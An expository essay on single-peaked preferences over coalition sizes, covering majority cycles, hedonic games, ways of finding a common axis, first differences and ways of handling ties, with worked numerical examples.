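# Single-peaked preferences and the design of payoffs over coalition sizes

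## Rankings, majorities and coalition sizes

Economists and political scientists study single-peaked preferences in social choice theory, the field concerned with how groups make decisions. An agent has single-peaked preferences when the options can be arranged in a line so that the agent has one favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. For example, a diner might like a party of four best, three or five less, and two or six less still. Duncan Black described the pattern in 1948 and Kenneth Arrow reached it independently in 1951, according to the survey by Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*. Black was studying voting, where single-peaked preferences prevent majority votes over three or more options from forming a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

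Single-peaked preferences suit group sizes well because sizes have a natural order and people often have a favourite. A teacher or restaurant owner can change which size people like best by attaching a workload or a price to each one. Studying these preferences and how to influence them requires some tools from social choice and from game theory, the mathematical study of agents whose results depend on each other's actions.

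### Preferences and payoffs

In this literature, a preference is a ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, explain it with a questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the agent ticks one of three answers: I prefer x, I prefer y, or I find them equally desirable. The answers form a preference if they cover every pair and are transitive, meaning that an agent who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z. The ranking is strict if the agent never ticks "equally desirable" for two different options; otherwise it has ties.

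People do violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein ran an online questionnaire with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages, and only 15% of roughly 1,300 responses were free of contradictions. A quarter of the participants contradicted themselves over three packages, two of which were the same holiday with its features listed in a different order. The packages varied in city, hotel, food and price, and Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that people are more easily consistent when they attend to a single feature. Transitivity is probably a safer assumption for group sizes than for holidays, though nobody in that experiment ranked group sizes.

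The questionnaire deliberately has no box for "much better". The reason goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he argued that social scientists should only compare options as better or worse, since nobody could measure pleasure accurately.

A payoff function, or utility function, represents such a ranking with numbers. It gives each option x a number u(x), and u(x) is at least as large as u(y) exactly when the agent likes x at least as much as y. If an agent ranks group sizes 2, 4 and 6 in that order, best first, the payoffs u(2) = 5, u(4) = 3 and u(6) = 0 represent this ranking, and so do 500, 4 and −17. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that applying any increasing function to the payoffs gives numbers that represent the same preference. When payoffs represent only a ranking, it is therefore meaningless to say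 that size 2 is "two points better" than size 4.

Payments change this. Suppose that the numbers 5, 3 and 0 are the amounts of money each size is worth to the agent, and that a payment adds to them. An offer of 2.50 for being in a group of four raises the value of that size to 5.50, above the 5 for a pair, so the agent switches. A second agent ranks the sizes in the same order but values them at 10, 6 and 0. The same offer raises size 4 only to 8.50, so this agent still prefers the pair. Economists call payoffs that add up with money in this way quasi-linear. Jackson and Nicolò (2001) point out in *The Strategy-Proof Provision of Public Goods under Congestion and Crowding Preferences* that, with such payoffs, achieving an efficient outcome requires finding out the strength of people's preferences as well as their order.

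### Majorities and the three-voter cycle

A profile is the list of all agents' rankings. When there are only two options, a profile is enough to apply majority rule, and May's theorem is a good argument for doing so. *Models in Political Economy* (Osborne, 2025) presents the theorem, which shows that majority rule is the only method that treats all individuals alike, treats both options alike, and breaks a tie in favour of an option that gains support.

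With three or more options, one can still compare them two at a time. The majority relation records the results: x beats y if more agents prefer x to y than prefer y to x, and x ties with y if the two numbers are equal. An option that beats every other is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about voting in the eighteenth century. A weak Condorcet winner beats or ties with every other. (Usage varies. Osborne gives the plain name to the weak kind and adds "strict" for an option that wins every comparison.)

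A Condorcet winner need not exist. Suppose three people are setting up a reading group and have to decide whether it should have 2, 4 or 6 members. Their rankings are as follows.

| | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Middle | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Worst | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Voters A and C prefer 2 to 4, A and B prefer 4 to 6, and B and C prefer 6 to 2. The majority relation is therefore cyclic, even though each voter's ranking is transitive. Whichever size the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative.

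The cycle also gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the group votes first on 2 against 4 and then on the winner against 6, the result is 6. Starting with 4 against 6 leads to 2, and starting with 6 against 2 leads to 4. The size that enters last always wins, provided that voters follow their rankings in each vote.

Three voters with strict rankings of three options can form 216 profiles, and 12 of those, or one in eighteen, produce a majority cycle. The share of profiles without a Condorcet winner rises only slightly with larger electorates. Osborne reports that at least 91% of the possible profiles over three options have a Condorcet winner, however many voters there are. The corresponding figure falls as options are added, and is about 58% with eight. These percentages count every profile as equally likely, which is not true of any real electorate. Elkind and colleagues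 cite several empirical studies in which cycles appear to be rare in actual elections.

Even when cycles are rare, removing one voter can create one. If a fourth person with A's ranking, 2-4-6, joins the three above, 2 beats 4 and 4 beats 6 by three votes to one, while 6 and 2 tie at two votes each. Size 2 is then a weak Condorcet winner, but the cycle returns if the fourth person leaves. Elkind and colleagues use this pattern to show that a profile can lose its winner when one voter leaves, which is one reason to look for a property of the rankings themselves that rules out cycles. Voter C's ranking suggests what that property must exclude, since C prefers both 2 and 6 to 4, the size between them.

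### Coalitions and size preferences

A coalition is any non-empty set of agents, including a set with one member. The coalition of all agents is called the grand coalition. A partition divides the agents into coalitions so that each agent belongs to exactly one. For example, if the agents are Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, one partition pairs Ana with Ben and Cleo with Dan, and another leaves Ana alone and puts the other three together.

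In a hedonic game, agents split into coalitions and each cares only about the coalition it is in. If neither Cleo nor Dan is in Ana's coalition, for example, she does not care whether the two are together. Drèze and Greenberg drew attention to this "hedonic aspect" of group membership in 1980, as Suksompong (2018) recounts in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*. Much of the later work builds on Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*.

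In the general model, each of n agents must rank the 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions it could belong to. In a class of twenty pupils, each pupil would have to rank 524,288 coalitions. A size preference ranks coalitions only by their number of members, so any two coalitions of the same size tie and each pupil has only twenty sizes to rank. Like most authors, Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski call hedonic games of this kind anonymous in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* (2022). The term means that the identities of the members do not matter.

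Whether it is fair to assume that people care only about the size of their group depends on the case. One test is whether the others would mind if one member were replaced by somebody else. If a bill of 60 is split equally, each person pays 30 in a party of two, 20 in a party of three and 15 in a party of four, whoever the others are. The users of a swimming pool or a toll road are mostly strangers, so Jackson and Nicolò let people care only about how many share such a facility. In their examples, more users mean more crowding but a smaller share of the cost for each, and where both matter, a person may like some intermediate number best. Suksompong adds the examples of a teacher who gives project groups of different sizes different amounts of work, and a restaurant that sets its prices or portions by the size of the party.

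Coalition size alone cannot express preferences based on friendship. In *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (2025), agents care about who is a friend and who is an enemy. Size is also insufficient when agents have complementary skills. *Essays on Economic Design and Coalition Formation* describes a biotech firm that may not open a new laboratory if it cannot hire experts in all the areas the work requires, so five chemists cannot replace one chemist and four experts in other areas. In Suksompong's police department example, a subdivision's value to an officer depends on colleagues' specialties and on how well particular teams get on. Some cases fall in between. In one class of games that Brandt and colleagues study, agents come in two types and care about the proportion of each type in their coalition, so their preferences don't depend on individual identities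 but still depend on more than size.

In some situations, only the size of a group matters at first, but later it also matters who belongs to it. In a crowded workshop where each newcomer takes up one bench, only the number of people matters until one member learns to repair the lathe. After that, it also matters a good deal whether that member is in the group.

### One common size, or several groups

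Size preferences raise two problems that are easy to confuse. In the first, people who disagree about size have to choose one common size, as the founders of the reading group did. This is a collective choice problem, so the majority relation and the Condorcet winner apply to it directly. Jackson and Nicolò study a related problem with a single facility, where the decision covers both its location or level and who may use it. They mention a nature park, where people have to agree on the number of visitors per year. Those who do not get in cannot open a park of their own.

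The other problem is to sort agents into several groups at once. Each agent then experiences only the size of its own group, and groups can differ in size, so disagreement about the best size may do no harm. For example, if two of six people like pairs best and the other four like groups of four best, dividing them into one pair and one group of four gives everybody their favourite size. A vote on one common size would disappoint the two who like pairs.

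Agents who agree on the best coalition size may still be unable to all have it. Suksompong gives an example with three agents who each receive a payoff of 1 in a pair and 0 in a coalition of any other size. The sizes in a partition must add up to the number of agents, so the three cannot all be in pairs. Either at least one is alone or all three share a group. When not everyone can have their favourite size, whether an outcome counts as stable depends on which moves the agents are free to make, and game theorists have several notions of stability to reflect this.

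### What a designer does

Brandt and colleagues observe that most research on hedonic games assumes a central authority that collects everyone's preferences, computes a stable partition and can enforce it. In their own model there is no such authority, and agents join or leave coalitions as they like. A designer who sets payoffs by coalition size falls between these two cases, because the agents still decide where to go or how to vote. For example, a teacher acts as a designer by announcing that pairs must write ten pages and groups of four must write sixteen, then letting the pupils find their own partners instead of assigning them.

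If pupils care only about the workload, one announcement gives them all the same ranking of sizes. Suksompong studies this case, in which all agents share a single function of size. Usually people also have their own preferences over group sizes. If agent i values a group of s members at vᵢ(s), and the designer's payment p(s) adds to that value, then agent i ranks sizes by vᵢ(s) + p(s).

The designer therefore has only fairly coarse control. The schedule p cannot reward Ana for working with Ben specifically. It also affects people unequally, since the same 2.50 that moves one agent from a pair to a group of four leaves another agent, with the same ranking but wider gaps, in the pair. Preferences also need not be single-peaked when payoffs depend on size, as Suksompong notes for examples like a restaurant that has tables for two and four and adds a surcharge for parties of three. Its guests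 may like both two and four better than three.

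## The definition of single-peaked preferences on an axis

A valley is three options in left-to-right order of which the agent likes the middle one least. For example, a guest who prefers parties of two and four to a party of three has a valley at three. Single-peaked rankings have no valleys, although the standard definition starts from the agent's favourite option rather than from valleys.

An axis is a left-to-right order of the options. A strict ranking with top option p, called the peak, is single-peaked on this axis if the agent prefers b to a whenever b lies between p and a. Two options on opposite sides of the peak may be ranked in either order.

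When the sizes 1 to 7 are placed in numerical order, the ranking 4-5-6-3-7-2-1, best first, is single-peaked. Its peak is 4. Above the peak the agent prefers 5 to 6 and 6 to 7, and below it 3 to 2 and 2 to 1. The ranking is not symmetric, since the agent prefers 6 to 3 even though 6 is two steps from the peak and 3 is only one. The organiser of a seminar might rank sizes this way if a few extra people do little harm but a missing one spoils the discussion.

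A ranking that begins 4-2 is not single-peaked, whatever follows, because 3 lies between 4 and 2 and the agent ranks it below 2. The same problem arises if one of seven friends wants all seven to travel together and would otherwise rather go alone. This friend ranks size 7 first and size 1 second, but single-peakedness requires all five sizes between them to come before 1.

### Valleys, neighbours and intervals

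For a strict ranking and a fixed axis, the definition is equivalent to each of these conditions:

- The ranking has no valley.
- The ranking has no valley among three neighbouring options.
- For every option c, the options that the agent likes at least as much as c form an unbroken interval of the axis.

A single-peaked ranking has no valley, meaning that if b lies between a and c on the axis, with a on the left, then b is not the worst of the three. If b is the peak, the agent prefers it to both a and c. If the peak is to the left of b, then b lies between the peak and c, so the agent prefers b to c. If the peak is to the right of b, then b lies between the peak and a, so the agent prefers b to a. In every case, the agent prefers b to at least one of the other two.

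Checking triples of consecutive options is enough because every valley contains a valley of three consecutive options. Suppose a, b, c is a valley. The option the agent likes least on the stretch of the axis from a to c is neither a nor c, since b is worse than both. It therefore has a neighbour on each side within the stretch, and the agent prefers both neighbours to it. With seven sizes, this reduces the number of triples to check from 35 to 5.

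The interval condition follows from the absence of valleys. If the set of options at least as good as c had a gap, some option e outside the set would lie between two members d and f. The agent likes d and f at least as much as c, and likes c more than e, so there would be a valley at e. The interval condition also implies the original definition. If b lies between the peak p and another option a, the set of options at least as good as a contains both a and p, so it also contains b. Because the ranking is strict, the agent prefers b to a.

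For the ranking 4-5-6-3-7-2-1, the sets of top-ranked sizes are {4}, {4, 5}, {4, 5, 6}, {3, 4, 5, 6} and so on. Each later set adds one size to the left or right end of the previous interval. A ranking that begins 4-2 is not single-peaked, because {2, 4} skips 3.

According to Elkind and colleagues, the definition in terms of the peak follows the spirit of Black's original 1948 definition, while Arrow's 1951 version was essentially the no-valley condition. Black thought in terms of graphs and expected that in some practical problems committee members' valuations would look like "isolated points on single-peaked curves", a phrase that Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, quotes from his paper. His cases included quantities such as the legal school-leaving age. His results depend only on the rankings, not on the exact shape of the curves.

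Arrow's version is convenient when options or agents are removed, because removing them can't create a valley and so a single-peaked profile stays single-peaked. A profile with a Condorcet winner, however, can stop having one after a removal, as happened when the reading group's fourth member left.

The interval condition also makes it easy to count the rankings that fit an axis. The option in last place must be one of the two ends of the axis, because the others must form an interval. The option in next-to-last place must be an end of what remains, and so on until only the peak is left. With m options there are m − 1 choices between two ends, so 2ᵐ⁻¹ rankings fit the axis. For seven sizes, that is 64 of the 5,040 possible rankings.

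Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, in *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, count the same rankings by their peaks. The peak fixes the order of the sizes on each side of it, so rankings with the same peak differ only in how the two sides interleave. If the peak is 4, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six remaining places go to sizes 3, 2 and 1. Peaks 1 to 7 give 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1 rankings, respectively.

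### What single-peaked does not mean

Many applications make the stronger assumption that each agent has an ideal point on a line and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, calls these preferences Euclidean. If the sizes are evenly spaced, the lopsided ranking 4-5-6-3-7-2-1 is not Euclidean, because a point closest to 4 can't be nearer to 6 than to 3. Only two of the 20 single-peaked rankings with peak 4 are Euclidean: 4-5-3-6-2-7-1, for ideal points slightly above 4, and 4-3-5-2-6-1-7, for ideal points slightly below it. Over all peaks, 12 of the 64 single-peaked rankings are Euclidean.

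The stronger assumption also allows stronger inferences. If we know only that an agent with single-peaked preferences prefers size 3 to size 6, the peak could be anything from 1 to 5. If the preferences are Euclidean, the ideal point must lie below 4.5, halfway between the two sizes. The extra assumption is hard to justify for group sizes, because having one person too few often causes different problems from having one too many.

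Unlike single-peakedness, concavity depends on the payoff numbers and not just on the ranking of sizes. A payoff function over sizes is concave if each additional member adds no more to the payoff than the previous one did. Once such a payoff starts to fall, it keeps falling, so if there are no ties, the ranking it represents is single-peaked. A payoff function that represents a single-peaked ranking need not be concave, as two sets of payoffs for the ranking 4-5-6-3-7-2-1 show.

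| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave payoff | 0 | 6 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| Non-concave payoff | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

In the first row the changes are +6, +5, +4, −1, −2 and −3, which decrease throughout. In the second row they begin +1, +2, +6, so the payoff isn't concave, but the ranking is the same. Any strict single-peaked ranking of finitely many options can be represented by a concave payoff function, because one can assign payoffs from the top of the ranking down and make each one low enough to keep the function concave. So if payoffs only represent a ranking, requiring concavity doesn't rule out any of these rankings.

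Single-dipped preferences, also called single-caved, are the reverse of single-peaked preferences. The agent has one least-liked option, and options get better the further they lie from it. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a polluting factory that everyone wants as far from home as possible. Over group sizes, the ranking 7-1-6-2-5-3-4 is single-dipped, with its lowest point at 4. This ranking is one way to complete the "everyone or nobody" ranking.

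A profile is single-crossing if the agents, rather than the options, can be placed in a line so that the following holds for every pair of options. All the agents who prefer one option are on one side, and all those who prefer the other are on the opposite side. Income taxes are a common example, with agents ordered by income. If someone prefers a higher tax rate to a lower one, people with smaller incomes plausibly agree. Three agents with the rankings 2-4-6, 6-2-4 and 6-4-2, in that order, form a single-crossing profile. This profile is not single-peaked on any axis, because each of the three sizes is somebody's last choice, and in a single-peaked profile the middle of three options is never anyone's last choice.

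A single-peaked profile need not be single-crossing. The rankings 4-3-2-5, 4-3-5-2, 3-4-2-5 and 3-4-5-2 are all single-peaked on the numerical order. If the four agents could be lined up in a single-crossing order, any two who agree about 3 and 4 would have to be next to each other, and so would any two who agree about 2 and 5. Each agent would then need two neighbours, but the agents at the ends of a line have only one. Euclidean preferences on a line imply both properties, as Elkind and colleagues prove, though a profile can have both without being Euclidean.

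### Why the agents must share an axis

Calling one agent's preferences single-peaked is uninformative unless the axis is given, because any ranking is single-peaked on some axis. For example, the ranking itself can serve as the axis, with the peak at the left end. More generally, one can put the peak down first and then place each further option, in order of preference, to the left or right of those already there. Every choice of sides works, so a ranking of m options is single-peaked on 2ᵐ⁻¹ axes. Even the single-dipped ranking 7-1-6-2-5-3-4 of coalition sizes is single-peaked on the axis 3-2-1-7-6-5-4, which places size 1 ("alone") next to size 7 ("everyone").

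The assumption requires a single axis that works for all the agents. Ballester and Haeringer (2010), in *A characterization of the single-peaked domain*, point out that finding an axis for one person is trivial but finding a common one is difficult. Arrow discussed the idea under the heading of similarity. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, explain that agents are similar in the dimension they use to form their preferences, though their rankings can still differ. One agent may like pairs best and another groups of seven. Two agents can even rank all the sizes in opposite orders, 1-2-3-4-5-6-7 and 7-6-5-4-3-2-1, and both have single-peaked preferences on the numerical axis.

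It therefore matters whether a theorem assumes a fixed axis or only that some common axis exists. With a fixed axis, one can check each agent separately. For group sizes, the obvious axis is the numerical order, and a profile that fits it is called naturally single-peaked. A profile is called generally single-peaked if it fits some common order of the sizes, numerical or not. This must be checked for the whole profile, because two agents' preferences may each be single-peaked on some order even if no single order fits both.

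In the reading group's majority cycle, any two voters are single-peaked on a shared axis, but no axis fits all three. A ranks the sizes 2-4-6 from best to worst, B ranks them 4-6-2, and C ranks them 6-2-4. A and B share the axis 2-4-6, B and C share 2-6-4, and A and C share 4-2-6. Of the 216 possible profiles for three voters, 64 are single-peaked on the numerical order and 168 on at least one order. The other 48 include every profile with a majority cycle.

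Under the weaker assumption, if a voting rule also has to work out the axis from agents' reported preferences, an agent may be able to change the axis by misreporting. When agents report their own preferences, Elkind and colleagues therefore consider it more natural to study voting rules with an axis that everyone knows in advance.

### Finding an axis from rankings

Sometimes the axis is unknown but rankings are available. Escoffier and colleagues suggest that a method for finding the axis can be used to recover a hidden order of the options from a sample of votes, and to test whether single-peaked preferences are a reasonable assumption.

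Their method builds the axis from the ends inward, using the fact that any option an agent ranks last must be at an end. Anywhere else, it would have an option on each side that the agent prefers, creating a valley in that agent's preferences. So at most two different options can be ranked last across the whole profile. Likewise, among any three options, no agent ranks the middle one last.

If two different options come last in different rankings, they go at opposite ends of the axis. If everyone ranks the same option last, it can go at either end. One then removes the placed options from all the rankings and looks at which of the remaining options come last.

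Once both ends are filled, the options already placed can restrict where new ones go. Let l and r be the innermost options placed so far on the left and right, and let x be last among the unplaced options for some agent. Suppose an agent prefers l to x and x to r, and also prefers some unplaced option t to x. Then x must go next to r. If it went next to l, it would lie between l and t, both of which the agent prefers to x. By the same argument, x must go next to l if an agent prefers r to x, x to l, and some unplaced option to x. The search fails if the agents' preferences require x to go on both sides, or require two options to go in the same place.

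Take three guests at the restaurant with the surcharge for parties of three. They rank the sizes 1 to 4 as follows.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Worst | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The numerical order doesn't work, because Ana prefers both 2 and 4 to 3. We can look for another axis by starting with the sizes ranked last. Ana ranks 3 last and the others rank 1 last, so 1 goes on the left and 3 on the right. Of the remaining sizes, 2 and 4, Ana ranks 4 last, while Ben and Cleo rank 2 last.

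Ana and Ben both rank 2 and 4 above 1 and 3, so their rankings don't restrict the next step. Cleo's ranking does, because she prefers 3 to 2 and 2 to 1, and also prefers 4, the other unplaced size, to 2. Size 2 must therefore go next to 1, since putting it next to 3 would give the axis 1-4-2-3, where Cleo's ranking has a valley at 2. The resulting axis is 1-2-4-3, and all three rankings are single-peaked on it.

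Now suppose that Dan joins them with the ranking 4-1-2-3. He ranks 3 last, so the ends of the axis stay the same. But he prefers both 1 and 4 to 2, so 2 cannot lie between them and must be next to 3. Cleo's ranking already requires 2 to be next to 1, so the four guests have no common axis.

Reversing an axis keeps the preferences single-peaked, so there are always at least two axes. Elkind and colleagues describe how to find any others, using a 1994 result by Doignon and Falmagne. If every agent ranks a set of options above all the rest, reversing the part of the axis that the set occupies also gives a valid axis. Combinations of these reversals produce all the axes and no others. Ana and Ben both rank {2, 4} above {1, 3}, so their rankings fit four axes: 1-2-4-3, 1-4-2-3 and the reverses of both. Adding Cleo's ranking rules out two of them.

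Bartholdi and Trick published the first algorithm for finding an axis in 1986. It applies the interval condition directly. Each agent's top option, top two options, top three and so on become rows of a matrix with one column per option, where a one marks an option in the set and a zero marks an option outside it. An axis is then an order of the columns in which the ones in every row are consecutive. For m options and n agents, this takes time proportional to m²n. The method of Escoffier and colleagues takes time proportional to mn, about as long as reading the rankings.

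### Patterns that rule out an axis

Cleo's and Dan's rankings, 4-3-2-1 and 4-1-2-3, are alone enough to rule out a common axis. Cleo ranks size 1 last and Dan ranks size 3 last, so those sizes must be the ends of the axis. Each person's top two sizes must be neighbours, so 4 must be next to both 3 and 1. That leaves no place for size 2.

Ballester and Haeringer prove that every failure comes from a pattern this small. A profile is single-peaked on some axis if and only if it contains neither of the following:

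- three options each of which some agent ranks below the other two;
- two agents who rank three options in opposite orders, while both prefer some fourth option to the middle one of the three.

The reading group's cycle fits the three-option pattern. Cleo and Dan's rankings fit the four-option pattern, since they rank 3, 2 and 1 in opposite orders and both prefer 4 to 2. Elkind and colleagues count five forbidden profiles of complete rankings, treating profiles that differ only in the names of options or agents as the same. Two of the five have three agents and three options, and the other three have two agents and four options.

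A profile can have an axis for every set of three options but no axis for all the options together. Ken-ichi Inada found an example in 1964 with four agents and four options. Ballester and Haeringer noticed that two of his four agents were unnecessary. Two agents are enough, as Cleo and Dan show, because they can rank at most two of any three options last, so every set of three has an axis.

This also limits what we can conclude from finding a common axis. Two agents ranking three options always have one, whatever their rankings, so finding it is no evidence that they see the options along the same dimension. The test is strict for larger profiles, where a single agent such as Dan can make it fail. When the axis is known in advance, the number of agents whose rankings contain a valley is a simple measure of how far the profile is from fitting it.

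## Single-peaked preferences over whole numbers

When the sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on stand in numerical order, an agent's first differences show whether its preferences are single-peaked. The first difference at size s is the change in the agent's payoff when the coalition grows from s to s + 1 members:

d(s) = u(s + 1) − u(s)

The preferences are single-peaked with peak p exactly when d(s) is positive for every s below p and negative for every s at or above p.

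One direction follows from the definition. Below the peak, size s + 1 is nearer to p than s is, so the agent prefers it and d(s) is positive. At or above the peak, s + 1 is further from p than s is, so d(s) is negative. Conversely, suppose the signs follow this pattern and b lies between p and a larger size a. Then u(a) − u(b) is the sum of d(b) through d(a − 1). Every term is negative, so the agent prefers b to a. The same argument works below the peak with the signs reversed.

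A guitarist who likes playing in trios might have the payoffs 1, 2, 9, 8 and 3 for groups of one to five. The first differences are +1, +7, −1 and −5, so the peak is at size 3. A restaurant guest with the payoffs 1, 5, 3 and 6 for parties of one to four has first differences of +4, −2 and +3. A minus followed by a plus means there is a valley, here at size 3.

Seven sizes have six first differences, with 64 possible combinations of plus and minus signs. Only seven of these combinations are single-peaked, one for each possible peak. The signs don't determine the whole ranking, because they don't show how the agent compares sizes on opposite sides of the peak. For example, all 20 single-peaked rankings with peak 4 have the pattern + + + − − −.

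### Falling first differences

A payoff function is concave if its first differences never increase, so their signs can change only from plus to minus. Payoffs with a single peak need not be concave. The guitarist's are not, because the third player adds 7 and the second adds only 1. Many groups need a minimum number of members to work well, so their payoffs are likely to show the same pattern.

Under strict concavity, the first differences strictly fall, so at most one is zero. At most two sizes can therefore tie for best, and they must be neighbours. *Screening with Discrete Types and Discrete Contracts* (2025) applies this to a buyer who must order a whole number of units. At the best quantity, the last unit adds at least as much value as it costs, and one more would add at most what it costs. If q units are worth 50q − q²/2 to the buyer and each has an effective cost of 3, the best order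 is 47. At an effective cost of 2.5, the 48th unit adds exactly what it costs, so 47 and 48 tie.

### Three ways to treat ties

A first difference of zero means that the agent finds two neighbouring sizes equally desirable. Authors differ on where they allow this.

Under the strict definition, which Elkind and colleagues attribute to Black, no first difference is zero. An agent may be indifferent between one size below the peak and one above it, but never among three or more sizes. Arrow's version also lets the two best options tie. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2026) uses the strict definition for people who care how many of the offices next to theirs are occupied. Each person has one ideal number of neighbours, which may be zero, and the payoff strictly rises up to that number and strictly falls after it.

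Single-plateaued preferences may have a flat top. *Single-Peaked Consistency for Weak Orders Is Easy* (2014) defines them by splitting the axis into a rising segment, a plateau of equally good best options and a falling segment, where the rising and falling segments may be empty. In *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, Berga and Moreno (2007) treat single-peaked preferences as the special case in which the plateau is a single point.

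The weak definition allows flat stretches anywhere, as long as no plus comes after a minus. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, call such preferences "possibly single-peaked", because some way of breaking the ties produces a strict single-peaked ranking.

| Payoffs for sizes 1 to 5 | First differences | Strict | Single-plateaued | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
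| 1, 4, 6, 3, 2 | + + − − | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 4, 6, 6, 2 | + + 0 − | no | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 4, 6, 2 | 0 + + − | no | no | yes |
| 4, 2, 2, 5, 1 | − 0 + − | no | no | no |

Someone who wants to play a board game that needs at least three players might have payoffs 0, 0, 4, 6 and 2 for sizes 1 to 5. Sizes 1 and 2 tie because neither is enough to play, and only the weak definition permits this tie. It requires only that some way of breaking the ties gives a single-peaked ranking. Breaking the tie in favour of 2 gives 4-3-5-2-1, which is single-peaked. Breaking it in favour of 1 gives 4-3-5-1-2, which is not, because it has a valley at 2.

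Papers on coalitions generally use the weak definition. In *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games*, Boehmer and Elkind (2019) define it so that each agent has a preferred size and likes any size at least as much as those further away on the same side. *ε-fractional core stability in Hedonic Games* (Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues, 2023) also uses weak inequalities, and Brandt and colleagues' condition excludes only valleys. An agent who is indifferent between all sizes therefore counts as single-peaked, as does one who accepts any size from three to five and rejects the rest. Brandt and colleagues also assume strict preferences where a proof needs them, for example to bound how many moves agents make before they settle.

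These differences matter when one applies a voting theorem to coalition sizes. Elkind and colleagues note that a weak Condorcet winner always exists under Black's strict definition but may not exist under the weak one.

Flat stretches also make it harder to search for the best size step by step. Under the strict definition, a size that the agent prefers to both its neighbours must be the peak. *Count Data Models with Heterogeneous Peer Effects under Rational Expectations* (2024) proves a similar result that allows ties. For a concave function, a whole number with a neighbour on each side gives the highest payoff exactly when neither neighbour gives a higher one. Under the weak definition, a size can be at least as good as both its neighbours without being the best. With payoffs of 2, 2, 2, 5 and 1 for sizes 1 to 5, neither neighbour of size 2 is better, but size 4 is best. An organiser who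 starts with two people and stops when neither adding nor removing one helps would never find size 4.

### Peaks at the ends, and no peak at all

If the peak is 1, every first difference is negative and the agent always prefers a smaller coalition. If the peak is n, the largest possible size, the agent always prefers a larger one. Both rankings are single-peaked, even though a graph of the payoffs would have no hump.

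When there is no largest size, an agent may have no peak. With u(s) = s, for example, every size is worse than the next. This can happen even when payoffs are bounded, since u(s) = 1 − 1/s stays below 1 but rises with each additional member. Neither ranking has a valley, so the absence of valleys guarantees a single peak only when the number of sizes is finite or a best size is known to exist.

A best size always exists when the number of sizes is limited, since a finite list of payoffs has a highest one. When sizes are unlimited, a best size still exists if payoffs stop rising at some point, because the best size up to that point is then the best overall. If the ranking has no valleys, a single fall in the payoff proves that payoffs stop rising. For example, if the agent likes a group of nine less than a group of eight, any later rise would create a valley, so a best size exists and is at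 most eight.

A coalition can't have more members than there are agents, so an agent's peak may reflect this limit more than the agent's taste. In the buyer's problem in *Screening with Discrete Types and Discrete Contracts*, a buyer who can order up to 50 units does best with 49 at an effective unit cost of 1, 47 or 48 at a cost of 2.5, and 44 at a cost of 6. With a limit of ten units, the best order is ten at all three costs. Similarly, two pupils whose ideal group sizes are 20 and 40 both have a peak of 12 in a class of 12. They rank all the available sizes in the same order, and their disagreement would appear only in a larger class.

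### Dropping sizes, rescaling payoffs and adding them

Some sizes may be infeasible. For instance, if a teacher wants to divide 12 pupils into equal groups, the possible sizes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. Single-peaked preferences stay single-peaked when the other sizes are removed. If the peak is infeasible, the new peak is either the closest feasible size below it or the closest one above it. A pupil who likes groups of five best will now like either four or six best, whichever the pupil ranked higher.

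After some sizes have dropped out, the test for concavity should compare the changes in payoff per added member. For example, if the payoffs for sizes 1 to 4 are 0, 6, 11 and 15, the first differences are +6, +5 and +4. Without size 3, the differences are +6 and +9, but the step from 2 to 4 adds two members. The changes per added member are therefore 6 and 4.5, which still fall.

Applying an increasing function to the payoffs leaves the ranking and its peak unchanged, but it need not preserve concavity. For example, the payoffs 0, 6, 11 and 15 rise by 6, 5 and 4, while their squares, 0, 36, 121 and 225, rise by 36, 85 and 104. Rounding never reverses the order of two payoffs, but it can make them equal. For example, 1.2, 1.4, 2.6 and 2.3 round to 1, 1, 3 and 2. The original payoffs satisfy the strict definition, but the rounded ones satisfy only the weak one.

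Adding two single-peaked payoff functions can produce a valley. Suppose a tenant cares about quiet and about sharing the rent, and the two concerns have the following values for households of one to five people.

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Savings on rent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

The tenant's payoff for quiet peaks at 1 and the payoff for savings peaks at 5. Their sum is lowest at 3, because a household of three loses most of the quiet without saving much rent. The tenant would therefore rather live alone or with four others. The same arithmetic applies if the two rows belong to different people and a landlord wants the size with the highest total payoff.

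Such a valley can appear only between the two peaks, because the sum rises where both payoffs rise and falls where both fall. Two strictly single-peaked payoff functions with the same peak therefore have a single-peaked sum. The sum of two concave payoffs has no valley even when their peaks differ, because its first differences are the sums of theirs and so never increase.

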